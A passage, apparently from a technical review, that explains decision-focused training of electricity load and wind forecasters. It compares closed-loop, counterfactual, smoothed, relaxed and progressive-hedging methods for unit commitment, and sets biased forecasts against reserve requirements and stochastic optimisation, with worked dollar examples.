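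Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the price distribution is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. Electricity prices occasionally spike, so the symmetry condition is doubtful for them.

Training this way can also produce inaccurate predictions. In an example with two roads, Elmachtoub and Grigas fitted a straight line to each road's cost. The least-squares lines followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so they led to the wrong road over part of the range. The lines fitted to the SPO loss matched the data very poorly, but because they crossed in the right place, they led to the correct road for every training example. If other people also use the forecast, a developer can combine the SPO loss with squared error.

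### Closed-loop training and matching the planned cost

*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) distinguishes two ways to put the optimiser inside the training loop. Closed-loop training minimises the average operating cost. For each training day, the computer solves the day-ahead problem and then the redispatch problem, then differentiates both in reverse order.

Counterfactual training leaves out redispatch and minimises the squared gap in planned cost described earlier. With *α*(*ŷ*) as the planned cost under the forecast, the loss is

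$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\alpha(\hat y_i)-\alpha(y_i)\big)^2$$

The planned costs under actual load, *α*(*y<sub>i</sub>*), don't depend on the forecaster, so the developer can calculate them once before training. The gradient is cheap too, thanks to a result called the envelope theorem. In the one-hour case, an extra megawatt in the forecast changes both plants' outputs by half a megawatt. To find the change in planned cost, however, there is no need to know that split. Both plants have a marginal cost of $50, so any small split of the extra megawatt adds about $50. In general, the derivative of the planned cost comes directly from the multipliers that the solver has already calculated:

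$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\hat y} = \pi$$

The KKT conditions then do not have to be differentiated. With Clarabel as the solver in both cases, Xu and Teng's software cut differentiation time in counterfactual training from 333 to 6 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data).

Counterfactual training saves time but optimises a different objective. In the one-hour case, the planned cost is $18,500 for the forecast of 500 MW, $20,540 for the actual load of 540 MW and $22,660 for a forecast of 580 MW. The gap is $2,040 for the under-forecast and $2,120 for the over-forecast, so counterfactual training penalises the over-forecast slightly more. It would do so even if a shortage on the day cost thousands of dollars, because the loss doesn't include that cost.

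Errors can also cancel over a day. If the forecast is 500 MW in one hour and 580 MW in another, and actual load is 540 MW in both, the planned total cost is only $80 too high, so the loss is close to zero even though both forecasts are wrong. Closed-loop training is the better choice for an operator mainly worried about expensive redispatch, and speed alone is a weak reason to use counterfactual training instead. Xu and colleagues note that the two methods lead to different forecaster parameters and that a forecaster trained with one does not carry over to the other.

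### The founding experiment

The idea of training a forecaster on the result of a decision is older than its use in power systems. Dias Garcia and colleagues trace it to Yoshua Bengio, who in 1997 trained a neural network for stock forecasts on the revenue of the resulting portfolio. Twenty years later, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, applied it to electricity. Their operator chooses output *z<sub>i</sub>* for each of the next 24 hours from a probabilistic forecast of load *y<sub>i</sub>*:

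$$\min_{z}\;\sum_{i=1}^{24}\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_s\max(y_i-z_i,0)+\gamma_e\max(z_i-y_i,0)+\tfrac12(z_i-y_i)^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |z_i-z_{i-1}|\le c_r$$

The penalties are *γ<sub>s</sub>* = 50 for shortage and *γ<sub>e</sub>* = 0.5 for excess. The ramp limit *c<sub>r</sub>* is 0.4 in the units of the load data. The squared term represents a preference for schedules close to actual load. It also makes the problem strongly convex, so the schedule has a well-defined derivative wherever the set of binding limits does not change.

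Donti and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on seven years of load data from PJM and tested it on the following 1.75 years. Its inputs included the previous day's load and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast, and indicators for weekends and holidays. They first trained it to minimise squared error, then adjusted its parameters to lower the task loss, which is the objective above calculated with actual load.

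They compared this network with one that minimised only the RMSE and one that minimised a cost-weighted RMSE, which periodically gave more weight to training examples that had led to a high task loss. They also tried a network that produced schedules without forecasting load, but it couldn't learn to stay within the ramp limit.

Over ten runs, the RMSE-trained network had the lowest RMSE, but the task-trained network's loss was 38.6% lower than the RMSE-trained network's and 8.6% lower than the cost-weighted network's. The cost-weighted network's results varied greatly from run to run.

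The 38.6% reduction is in imbalance penalties, not in the cost of running a power system. The objective includes no fuel costs, start-ups or transmission lines, and a perfect forecast would have a task loss of zero unless the ramp limit prevented the schedule from following load. The result is therefore closer to a reduction in regret. An operator whose regret is a few per cent of operating cost would save a much smaller percentage of that cost.

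#### How strong was the baseline?

Forecasts from the RMSE-trained baseline went into the same scheduling problem, which already accounted for the high cost of a shortage. Without the squared term and the ramp limit, the best schedule would be the 50/50.5 (about 0.990) quantile of load, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean if errors are normally distributed. The gain over this baseline therefore can't come simply from scheduling above the expected load.

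However, the baseline assumed that errors were normally distributed with a variance that did not change from day to day. Donti and colleagues knew that both assumptions were wrong but kept them because they are common and make the calculation easy. A simple example gives an idea of what the fixed variance can cost. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW on mild days and 140 MW on hot days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The standard deviation over all days is about 108 MW, so the baseline always schedules 251 MW above the mean. With penalties of $50 and $0.50 per MWh and no squared term, the expected costs are:

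| Margin above the mean forecast | Mild day (dollars per hour) | Hot day (dollars per hour) | Average (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 MW every day | 125 | 228 | 177 |
| 140 MW on mild days, 326 MW on hot days | 80 | 187 | 133 |

Matching the margin to the day lowers the average cost by about a quarter, with no better prediction of mean load. Training on task loss can have a similar effect by raising the network's mean forecast on days with large errors. But a network trained on pinball loss at the 0.99 level, or one that predicted a separate variance for each day, could also do this without differentiating an optimiser. Donti and colleagues tested neither. Their experiment is good evidence against assuming a fixed normal error distribution, but it does not show how much of the 38.6% improvement required training through the dispatch problem.

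#### When the model was correct

An inventory experiment by Donti and colleagues shows more directly when training on cost helps. A company orders stock before it knows demand, and pays different costs for ordering too much and too little. The researchers generated the demand data, so they knew the true relation between demand and the features used to predict it. They compared task-based training with maximum likelihood training, which chooses the model parameters that make the observed demand most probable.

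When the true relation and the model were both linear, likelihood training gave the lowest cost of the trained methods. A correct demand distribution leads to the best order, so training on cost had no systematic mistake to fix. When the true relation was nonlinear but the model was still linear, likelihood training did very poorly and task-based training did much better. The linear model could not fit the relation everywhere, and training on cost moved its errors to where they added less to the cost.

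Task-based training also did better in both comparisons that used a nonlinear model. One of these models could represent the true linear relation, but likelihood training needed more data to find it. Elmachtoub and Grigas report a similar pattern in their shortest-path experiments, where the advantage of their loss generally grew as the model became less suitable for the data. An operator can therefore expect a smaller gain from decision-focused training if the load model is already accurate and well calibrated.

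#### The battery result

Donti and colleagues also trained price forecasts for a battery that buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The objective combined profit with penalties for rapid charging and for moving far from half charge. They trained on about five years of data and tested on one.

The task-trained network had a lower average loss in all four settings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one setting, its loss was 95.88 ± 29.83 over ten runs, against 131.08 ± 144.86 for the RMSE-trained network. Its results varied less from run to run in every setting, which would be useful to a battery owner if it held up in a larger test. Prices enter this problem linearly, so only their mean matters, and a wrong variance would not affect the schedule. This may partly explain why the gain was less clear than for load.

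#### Dependence on one dispatch problem

A referee for NIPS 2017, the conference that published the study, asked how much such a forecaster might overfit to one task and whether it would work on a slightly different one. This matters to grid operators because plants close, fuel prices change and new lines open. Another referee objected that the method was not guaranteed to converge and doubted that it would be useful for non-convex problems.

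Xu and colleagues suggest a check for the first problem. For each of a set of validation days, the developer calculates the gradient of the cost under the old and new dispatch models, then takes the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If most values are high, further training under the old model would probably also lower costs under the new one. If many are zero or negative, the forecaster needs retraining. They present this as a diagnostic, not a guarantee, so it doesn't replace a closed-loop evaluation with the new model.

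### Larger networks

This kind of training requires solving and differentiating the dispatch problem for every day in every epoch, which long limited it to small systems. For a linear forecaster, a developer can avoid gradients by writing the KKT conditions for all the training examples into one large optimisation problem and solving for the forecaster's parameters. The solver can then find the best parameters to within a set tolerance. But the condition that only binding limits can have nonzero prices requires extra binary variables, so the problem grows quickly. Xu and colleagues used this approach on a 14-bus power system, adjusting only the last layer of a neural network on one week of hourly data.

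Dias Garcia and colleagues found that their exact method was too slow for large networks. Their heuristic method worked on networks of up to 13,659 buses and led to lower costs than least-squares forecasts, but they tested it only for planning an hour ahead.

Xu and Teng trained a neural network forecaster through all 24 linked hours of their 118-bus model, which has 34 generators, 10 solar plants and 10 wind plants. The redispatch problem alone has 24,432 inequality constraints. They first trained the forecaster for accuracy and then ran four epochs of decision-focused training on 255 days of data.

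Their software, DiffAPQP, saves time in three main ways. It keeps the problem in quadratic form, whereas CvxpyLayers converts it into a larger problem of a more general type. It can start each solution from the one found for the same day in the previous epoch, which helps with some solvers. When it differentiates the KKT conditions, it can leave out the limits that don't bind, as in the equations above. The table gives closed-loop results for two solvers, the open-source Clarabel and the commercial Gurobi.

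| Software and solver | Solving (minutes per epoch) | Differentiating (minutes per epoch) | Whole epoch (minutes) | Test cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvxpyLayers, Clarabel | 8.32 | 28.27 | 38.65 | 1.958 |
| DiffAPQP with all limits, Clarabel | 4.22 | 12.82 | 18.22 | 1.959 |
| DiffAPQP with binding limits only, Clarabel | 4.17 | 5.47 | 10.79 | 1.961 |
| DiffAPQP with binding limits only, Gurobi | 3.29 | 5.72 | 9.88 | 1.962 |

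Most of the improvement comes from faster differentiation of the dispatch problems, which in CvxpyLayers took more than three times as long as solving them. The drop from 38.65 to under 10 minutes per epoch also involves a change of solver, but with Clarabel in both packages the epoch was still 3.6 times as fast. Peak memory use fell by about half. The four epochs of training take about 40 minutes on a workstation limited to 32 processor cores, which is practical for a forecaster that needs occasional retraining.

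With matched solvers, the test costs of the two packages differed by at most 0.2%, so the faster method did little harm to the decisions. But both packages trained forecasters for cost, so the comparison measures speed and gives no new evidence on how much an operator would save by replacing a forecaster trained for accuracy. Xu and Teng's dispatch models are also continuous. They leave out on-off decisions, which would make the schedule jump as the forecast changes.

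## Training when generating units must be switched on a day ahead

Gradient training works only if a small change in the forecast changes the schedule slightly, but in unit commitment it often doesn't change the schedule at all. In the earlier one-hour example, where actual load is 700 MW, regret drops from $8,500 to zero when the forecast reaches 635 MW, because the operator then switches on the slow plant. The slope of regret is zero on both sides of that jump, so gradient descent would leave a forecast of 610 MW unchanged.

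The KKT conditions describe the best schedule only once the commitment is fixed, so differentiating them doesn't help. They show how the running plants would share an extra megawatt, but not whether another plant should be running. Developers have found several ways around this, but each takes more computing time or sacrifices some realism.

### Averaging over the jumps

One remedy keeps the on-off decisions but smooths their effect on the training cost. In *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the forecast and train on the average cost of the resulting schedules. Suppose the noise in the one-hour example has a standard deviation of 25 MW. At a forecast of 610 MW, the slow plant is switched on in about 16% of draws, and each megawatt added to the forecast lowers the average regret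 by roughly $80. At 560 MW, the noise is almost never large enough to switch on the plant, and each added megawatt lowers the average regret by less than $2. The developer therefore has to choose noise wide enough for the errors that matter.

The computer estimates the slope from *K* random draws:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\hat y+\sigma u_k,\,y)-J(\hat y,\,y)\big]\,u_k$$

Here *σ* is the size of the noise and each *u<sub>k</sub>* is a set of standard normal numbers, one for each hour. This requires solving the scheduling problem *K* + 1 times, with no differentiation. Meng and colleagues use four draws. In the one-hour example, all four draws would miss the jump about half the time, and the estimated slope would then be zero.

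The test used a 100 MW battery and German wind and solar data. The only on-off decision was whether the battery charged or discharged in each hour. Training on the smoothed cost gave a regret of 97.66, against 123.68 for training through a differentiable approximation of the battery and 128.37 for accuracy-based training. Its RMSE was the highest of the three, at 11.00 MW against 9.76 and 9.73. However, leaving the battery idle gave a regret of 114.70, which also beat the other two methods. Training on the smoothed cost led to less than half as much battery use as either of them, so some of its advantage may come from making the battery more cautious. A full unit commitment problem also takes much longer to solve than one battery's schedule, so solving it five times per gradient would be slow.

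### Letting a plant be partly on

The most common remedy is to relax the on-off variables, so that a plant can be, for example, 30% on during training. In the one-hour example, this replaces the jump with a steady slope, so gradient descent would raise the 610 MW forecast. But the relaxed model also assigns a cost to the harmless over-forecasts, so training lowers some forecasts unnecessarily.

Extra constraints can make the relaxation more realistic. Suppose a 300 MW plant can produce at most 100 MW in the hour it starts. If a simple relaxation switches on half the plant, that half can still produce 100 MW in its first hour. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth add a constraint that scales the limit with the fraction that starts:

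$$p_{g,t} \le \overline P_g u_{g,t} - (\overline P_g - R^s_g)\,v_{g,t}$$

When *u* and *v* are both 0.5, the limit is 150 − 100 = 50 MW, half of what the whole plant could produce. Similar constraints link the plant's output in each pair of neighbouring hours.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*, trained a wind forecaster with on-off decisions relaxed to allow fractions, then tested it with true on-off decisions. In their model, the cost of redispatch depends only on the gap between forecast and actual wind. An extra megawatt of forecast wind therefore saves the day-ahead marginal cost and adds the real-time one, so the gradient of total cost with respect to the forecast is the real-time marginal cost minus the day-ahead one. In a version without on-off decisions, training with this gradient took under four minutes, compared with 45 minutes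 when differentiating through the optimiser, and led to nearly the same cost.

When the test included on-off decisions, their forecaster led to lower costs than one trained on squared error, especially when there was more wind capacity. They didn't compare it with a forecaster trained on pinball loss, even though training on pinball loss at the 2/9 quantile achieved 89% of the saving in their test without on-off decisions. Much of the saving in the on-off test may likewise come from forecasting less wind, which a developer can do without a commitment model.

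### Keeping the least-cost requirement

Training for operating cost is a two-level problem. At the upper level, the developer chooses the forecaster's parameters *θ*. At the lower level, the operator chooses the cheapest plan for the resulting forecast:

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i(x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i \in \arg\min_{x}\,\{\text{planned cost of } x \text{ at forecast } \hat y_i(\theta)\}$$

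The condition on the right is the least-cost requirement. It matters because the operator doesn't know the actual load when choosing the plan *x<sub>i</sub>*, and so cannot choose the plan that will turn out best.

If the plan has no on-off decisions, the developer can replace the requirement that the plan be optimal with the KKT conditions and solve everything as one problem. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth tried this on a 24-bus network, relaxing the on-off decisions to continuous values. With one month of training data, solving the problem took 18 hours using extra binary variables to represent the KKT conditions and 39 minutes using a smooth approximation. They could not solve it with more than 30 days of data within their memory limit and three-day time limit. They also warn that relaxing the operator's problem can make the two-level problem look either cheaper or more expensive than it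 is, because it changes which plan the operator chooses.

Chen, Liu and Wu (2022), in *Towards Improving Operation Economics*, kept both the on-off decisions and the least-cost requirement. Their method has three steps:

1. Solve unit commitment for every training day with the current forecaster, and add each commitment to a list for that day.
2. Choose new parameters and new plans together. At the new forecast, no plan may have a higher planned cost than the best plan for any commitment on that day's list.
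3. Repeat with the new parameters until the best cost found is within 1% of a lower bound.

The list rules out plans that a cost-minimising operator would reject, so the computer doesn't have to check every possible commitment. When several commitments tie for the lowest planned cost, the method uses the one with the lowest operating cost. An operator couldn't do this the day before, so the costs calculated in training are slightly too low.

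Chen and colleagues trained on seven days of Belgian data for a 14-bus network, which took 786 seconds. Over four test weeks, the average cost was 2.54% lower than with the original forecasts, although the RMSE of the renewable forecasts rose from 21.0 to 23.2 MW. However, the training also adjusted the reserve requirements. Training only the renewable forecasts raised cost by 0.02%, while training only the reserve requirements lowered it by 1.77%. The experiment shows that exact training is possible on a small system, but gives little evidence that changing the forecasts alone saves money.

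Seven days is also very little data. The model has at least 72 parameters, and Chen and colleagues report that performance is generally best with about ten training days per parameter. That ratio would require about two years of data, but training time had already risen from 19 seconds for one day to 786 seconds for seven days.

### Learning a substitute for the optimiser

A developer can also train the forecaster using a model that approximates the optimiser. *Adaptive Decision-Objective Loss for Forecast-then-Optimize in Power Systems* (2023) fits a neural network that predicts the total cost of a decision from the forecast error, then uses the network as the training loss. This is a more flexible version of the fitted cost curves described earlier. The fitted loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck on a flat stretch above the minimum. Convexity also prevents the loss from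 reproducing a cost that stays flat, drops and stays flat again, as in the one-hour example.

*Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) replaces only the redispatch stage, using a network that estimates the expected redispatch cost from an on-off schedule and a summary of the possible outcomes. The network must be trained on varied schedules, but random ones rarely satisfy the constraints that link hours, and optimal ones alone cover too few cases. Even for a single plant, if it must stay on or off for at least four hours at a time, only about one in 3,500 random 24-hour patterns is allowed.

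Xu and Teng object that a substitute needs an extra dataset and may not work in operating conditions that dataset doesn't cover. If a plant closes or a new line opens, the developer has to run new simulations and refit the substitute before retraining the forecaster.

Kong, Cui and colleagues, in *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model*, replace the optimiser with a probability distribution over decisions. A decision *a* gets a higher probability when its expected cost under the forecast is lower:

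$$q(a \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}[f(y,a)\mid x]\big)$$

Before training, the developer solves the scheduling problem once for each past day, using actual load, to find the decision that would have been best. Training then raises the probability of those decisions, and a second term in the loss fits the distribution's overall shape. Training doesn't require solving or differentiating the scheduling problem. The method was tested on the same kind of 24-hour scheduling problem that Donti and colleagues used, which has no on-off decisions. It also samples candidate decisions from normal distributions, so a developer would have to change the sampling before applying the method to unit commitment.

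*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) trains a rule that decides which units to commit, instead of training a forecast. A mistake in such a rule can be worse than a forecast error, because the chosen units may be unable to meet load for lack of generating capacity, ramping ability or transmission capacity. The operator would also have to give up its existing scheduling process.

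### Splitting the problem by day

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth found a way to use a full year of data with on-off decisions and a network. In their problem, the operator has wind forecasts from two providers and must combine them into one net load forecast:

$$\hat y = \lambda_1 \hat y_1 + \lambda_2 \hat y_2, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

The weights are the same in every hour and at every location. Training adjusts them to minimize the average cost of commitment and redispatch.

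The days would be independent if they did not have to share the same weights. Progressive hedging, an established method for problems with many scenarios, lets each day *d* have its own weights *λ<sub>d</sub>* at first and then pulls them together:

1. Find the cheapest weights for each day separately, and average them to get *λ̄*.
2. Give each day a price *μ<sub>d</sub>* for differing from the average, and increase it by *ρ*(*λ<sub>d</sub>* − *λ̄*) in every round.
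3. Solve each day again with the price and a penalty for distance from the average:

$$\min\; C_d + \mu_d^\top\lambda_d + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert\lambda_d-\bar\lambda\rVert^2$$

4. Update the average, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until all days agree.

*C<sub>d</sub>* is the day's commitment and redispatch cost, and *ρ* is a constant that the developer chooses. The price keeps growing as long as a day's weights stay on the same side of the average, so it pushes them harder and harder toward the average.

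Suppose there are only two days. Day A costs 15,000(*λ* − 0.8)<sup>2</sup> dollars more than its minimum and day B costs 5,000(*λ* − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> dollars more than its own, where *λ* is the weight on the first forecast. At the same distance from its best weight, A's extra cost is three times B's, so the best shared weight is 0.65. The separate weights start at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which average 0.5. With *ρ* = 20,000, they become 0.56 and 0.60 in the next round, then 0.60 and 0.64. Their average rises to 0.58, then 0.62, and eventually reaches 0.65. The prices move it above 0.5 because a price of a given size shifts B's weight more than A's.

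Each daily problem is small, and many computers can work on them in parallel. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth also tested a faster version that re-solves only the one-third of days furthest from the average. With on-off decisions and a year of data, this version cut training time from 7.3 hours to 1.1 hours.

#### The missing requirement

To make each day easy to solve, the method drops the requirement that the plan be the cheapest one for the combined forecast, though the planned output must still match that forecast. It chooses the weights, the commitment and the redispatch together, with the actual wind already known.

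In the one-hour example, an operator with a forecast of 610 MW leaves the slow plant off, because that plan looks $3,200 cheaper. The training problem would switch the plant on, because it includes the actual load of 700 MW. The 610 MW forecast would then have zero regret in training, so training would not raise it.

Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier method of their own for the same omission. They argue that a forecaster trained on plans an operator wouldn't choose can fit the training days well but do badly on new ones, especially when there are few training days. An advantage of dropping the requirement is that the training problem becomes convex if the developer also relaxes the on-off variables. Progressive hedging is then certain to find the forecaster's best weights, which isn't guaranteed if the on-off variables are kept.

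### What the trained weights saved

The main experiment used a 24-bus network with six 400 MW wind farms and wind forecasts from two weather models. It treated load as known, so the results don't cover errors in load forecasts. After training, Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth simulated a year of ordinary unit commitment and redispatch with each set of weights. The table lists the results in order of the weight on the first forecast. The costs of plain averaging and of the single forecasts were calculated from the reported differences.

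| How the weights were chosen | Weight on first forecast | Training time (hours) | Average daily cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second forecast only | 0 | – | 1,852,131 |
| Trained without the network | 0.453 | 3.0 | 1,816,795 |
| In inverse proportion to RMSE | 0.483 | – | 1,840,149 |
| Trained without the network, faster version | 0.488 | 1.4 | 1,820,322 |
| Trained with relaxed commitment | 0.495 | 3.1 | 1,805,192 |
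| Trained with relaxed commitment, faster version | 0.498 | 1.2 | 1,805,590 |
| Plain average | 0.500 | – | 1,814,656 |
| Trained with on-off decisions, faster version | 0.501 | 1.1 | 1,805,905 |
| Trained with on-off decisions | 0.502 | 7.3 | 1,806,985 |
| First forecast only | 1 | – | 1,847,033 |

The combination trained with on-off decisions had a slightly higher RMSE than the one weighted by RMSE (0.382 against 0.379), but its daily cost was $33,164 (1.8%) lower. A plain average of the two forecasts, which needs no training, achieved $25,493 of that saving, so cost-based training added only $7,671 a day, or 0.4%.

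Even that gain is doubtful, because the trained weights are almost equal. Moving the weight from 0.500 to 0.502 changes the total wind forecast by at most 4.8 MW, and it changes that much only when one provider predicts full output from every farm and the other predicts none. The costs also don't change smoothly with the weight. Weights of 0.498 and 0.501 both cost about $9,000 a day less than a weight of 0.500. The RMSE weighting looks unlucky too, since a weight of 0.453, which is further from equal, cost $23,354 a day less.

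Real jumps in cost could produce this pattern. The difference of $7,671 a day comes to $2.8 million over a year, which equals the penalty for only 112 MWh of unserved load at the model's rate of $25,000 per MWh. One medium-sized plant left off during one hour of shortage could account for all of it. Solver tolerance is another possible cause. A tolerance of 0.01% would limit the error in planned cost to about $180 a day, but it wouldn't limit the difference in operating cost, which can be far larger, as in the one-hour example. Xu and Teng's test costs varied by 0.6% when they changed only the solver and its settings, which is more than the 0.4% difference here.

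In either case, an operator could not count on saving $7,671 a day in another year, because the jumps would probably occur at different weights. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth also tried nine values of *ρ* and kept the one with the lowest test cost, which biases the comparison in favour of the trained weights.

Comparisons between training methods need the same caution. Training with relaxed commitment led to costs $1,793 a day lower than training with on-off decisions, and Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth suspect that progressive hedging benefits from a convex problem. The difference is too small to establish such a benefit, though the relaxation did no visible harm. Training without the network led to costs $2,139 to $5,666 a day higher than plain averaging. They attribute this to ignoring full lines, which favoured the second forecast, one that tends to understate hourly swings in wind. That is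 plausible, but these differences are also smaller than the unexplained jumps.

With two providers, training chooses only one weight, which a direct search could find. Simulating the year at 21 weights from 0 to 1 would take 7,665 daily simulations, close to the roughly 8,000 daily problems that the faster version of progressive hedging solved in its run with on-off decisions. The direct search would keep both the on-off decisions and the least-cost requirement, and it would show how jaggedly the cost varies with the weight. Progressive hedging becomes more useful when there are many weights to choose, such as one for each location. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth mention this possibility but do not test it.

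The method did scale to a large network. On a 2,736-bus model of the Polish grid with 21 added wind farms, the faster version with relaxed commitment trained on a full year of data in about 20 hours. It saved $606 a day, or 0.5%, compared with plain averaging. The percentage is easier to interpret than the dollar amount because the reported daily cost, about $114,000, is less than a tenth of the cost on the 24-bus network. The weights were also unstable. Training on one month put 99.8% on the second forecast, while training on the full year put 64% on the first.

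## Whether to bias the forecast, raise the reserves or change the optimiser

Decision-focused training changes the forecast but not the scheduling software. An operator can also handle unequal costs by giving the software a full distribution of possible loads, or by requiring more reserve. All three can produce the same schedule on a given day, but they differ in how well they work when prices change, whether anyone else can use the forecast, and who pays.

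The earlier one-hour system has a base plant (up to 600 MW at $20 per MWh), a slow plant ($3,000 to start, then at least 100 MW at $35 per MWh) and a fast plant (up to 200 MW at $150 per MWh). Suppose load has a 60% chance of being 580 MW and a 40% chance of being 700 MW. If the forecast is the mean, 628 MW, the operator leaves the slow plant off, although switching it on would save $700 on average.

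| Approach | Slow plant | Expected cost (dollars) | Slow plant if the fast plant's price falls to $110 | Expected cost at that price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule from the mean, 628 MW | off | 17,760 | off | 16,160 |
| Minimise expected cost over both loads | on | 17,060 | off | 16,160 |
| Require 180 MW of reserve | on | 17,060 | on | 17,060 |
| Add 30 MW to the mean | on | 17,060 | on | 17,060 |

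The reserve requirement works because the base and fast plants have only 172 MW to spare at a forecast of 628 MW. Shifting the forecast to 658 MW works because the slow plant then looks cheaper than the fast one. Both were right at the fast plant's old price, but once that plant becomes cheaper, they waste $900 an hour until someone revises them.

### An honest forecast and a stochastic optimiser

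An honest forecast reports what the forecaster believes about load, without allowing for what errors will cost. A stochastic optimiser then weighs the costs itself. It takes *K* scenarios of load, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>K</sub>*, and chooses the day-ahead plan *x* that minimises

$$C(x) + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(x,y_k)$$

where *C* is the cost of the plan and *Q* is the cost of the best redispatch if load turns out to be *y<sub>k</sub>*. Ordinary software has to balance planned output against one forecast. In the stochastic version that Zhang and colleagues describe in their work on wind forecasting, the amount of wind power to count on is itself a decision.

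The main advantage is that the forecast and the costs stay separate. When a fuel price changes, the operator enters the new price and the same forecast remains valid (second row of the table), whereas a shifted forecast has to be retrained.

Operators with different attitudes to risk can also use the same unbiased distribution, even when no single-number forecast would suit them all. Zhang, Han and Shi (2024), in *Risk-Aware Value-Oriented Net Demand Forecasting for Virtual Power Plants*, train a forecast for an operator who wants to avoid very expensive hours. They minimise the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the costs at or above a chosen quantile, rather than the average of all costs. Suppose the probability of 700 MW in the example is only 30%. Leaving the slow plant off is then $600 cheaper on average, but the average cost of the worst 30% of hours is $27,000 with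 the plant off and $18,500 with it on. An operator who cares about average cost can schedule from the mean of 616 MW, while one who cares about the worst hours needs a forecast of at least 635 MW.

The approach depends on a good distribution. If the scenarios understate the chance of a high load, the optimiser will commit too little capacity, just as it would with a forecast that is too low. The approach also needs enough scenarios, and each one adds a redispatch problem to the calculation.

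Operators also have institutional reasons to keep their current software. Morales and colleagues report that the industry regards scheduling from a single forecast as simpler, more transparent, less demanding to compute and easier for market participants to accept. The owner of a plant that was not scheduled can check the decision against a merit order, the ranking of plants by cost, but would find it much harder to check a decision that depends on 50 scenarios.

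Stochastic market clearing also has difficulty maintaining both cost recovery and revenue adequacy, according to Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Sequential Market Coordination via Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*. Cost recovery means that every generator earns at least what it spends, and revenue adequacy means that the operator collects at least as much from buyers as it pays to sellers. A stochastic optimiser may schedule an expensive plant ahead of a cheaper one because it would be useful if load is high. That can pay off on average but still lose the plant's owner money whenever load is low. Zhang, Wen and colleagues cite a market design by Kazempour, Pinson and Hobbs that guarantees both properties in every scenario but gives up some of the cost saving.

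This objection is weaker in markets with on-off decisions, because ordinary unit commitment doesn't guarantee cost recovery there either. If the operator starts the slow plant for a load known to be 700 MW and pays it no more than its running cost of $35 per MWh, the plant doesn't recover its $3,000 start-up cost, so such markets already need side payments. The objection is stronger where the current rules let every generator recover its costs from the market price.

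### Holding more reserve

A reserve requirement adds two conditions to the usual balance between planned output *p* and forecast load *ŷ*. If unit *g* holds back *r<sub>g</sub>* megawatts and the system needs *R* in total,

$$\sum_g p_g = \hat y,\qquad p_g + r_g \le \overline P_g,\qquad \sum_g r_g \ge R$$

Operators already use such requirements, so raising *R* needs no new software. It also doesn't bias the forecast. Adding 100 MW to an hour's forecast schedules another 100 MWh of energy, which the operator has to cancel if load is as expected. If that energy costs $35 per MWh and cancelling it saves $25 per MWh, the precaution costs $1,000. Adding 100 MW of reserve only keeps capacity free. This costs nothing if a running plant has 100 MW to spare, but it costs $1,500 if the operator has to hold back 100 MW from a plant that generates at $20 per MWh and use one that generates at $35 instead.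 Which precaution is cheaper therefore depends on which plants are running.

The usual way to set *R* is a rule, such as enough reserve to cover 99% of past under-forecasts. Dias Garcia and colleagues criticise such rules, and the biased forecasts that go with them, for having no formal link to operating and reliability costs. Their method learns the requirement from cost instead. One model predicts load from recent data with parameters *θ*, another predicts the reserve requirement with parameters *φ*, and training chooses both sets to minimise

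$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i\big(x_i^*\big),\qquad x_i^* = \text{the cheapest plan for load } \hat y_i(\theta) \text{ and reserve } R_i(\varphi)$$

Here *J<sub>i</sub>* is the operating cost once the actual load in period *i* is known. Training only *φ* adds no bias to the forecast, but training both can.

On a 300-bus test network, learning the reserves alone saved 4.8%, while learning both the reserves and the forecast saved 11.4%. On models of the French and European grids, however, learning the reserves alone gave most of the saving. Dias Garcia and colleagues also found that the forecast needed less bias when the reserve requirement could vary with conditions known in advance. A fixed requirement is too large in calm hours and too small in volatile ones, and a biased forecast can partly correct this. Letting the reserve requirement vary is therefore a good first step for an operator who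 wants an unbiased forecast.

Morales and colleagues cite a 2018 study that supports this. In it, Dvorkin and colleagues used a similar two-level method to choose the reserve requirements in a European-style market, which made the market almost as cost-efficient as one run by a full stochastic optimiser.

A single system-wide reserve requirement doesn't ensure that the capacity is on the right side of a full transmission line. A fixed requirement also doesn't adjust to prices, as the opening example shows.

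An operator who sets reserve and bias separately may pay for the same protection twice. Learning the two together avoids this. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW. Covering 99% of hours takes about 233 MW above the mean. If the forecasting team has already added 133 MW, the system needs only another 100 MW of reserve. But if the reserve team doesn't know about the shift and adds 233 MW, the system is covered up to 366 MW above the mean, and load will exceed that level in about one hour in 8,000 instead of one in 100.

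### Shifting the forecast

In the third approach, the operator gives the existing software a deliberately biased forecast instead of the mean. This is the easiest approach to introduce, because the operator changes one input and keeps the optimiser, the market rules and the reserve requirements.

Morales and colleagues call this number a prescription. They start from the forecast the operator already has, *L<sup>F</sup>*, and replace it with a straight-line correction:

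$$\hat L = q_0 + q_1 L^F$$

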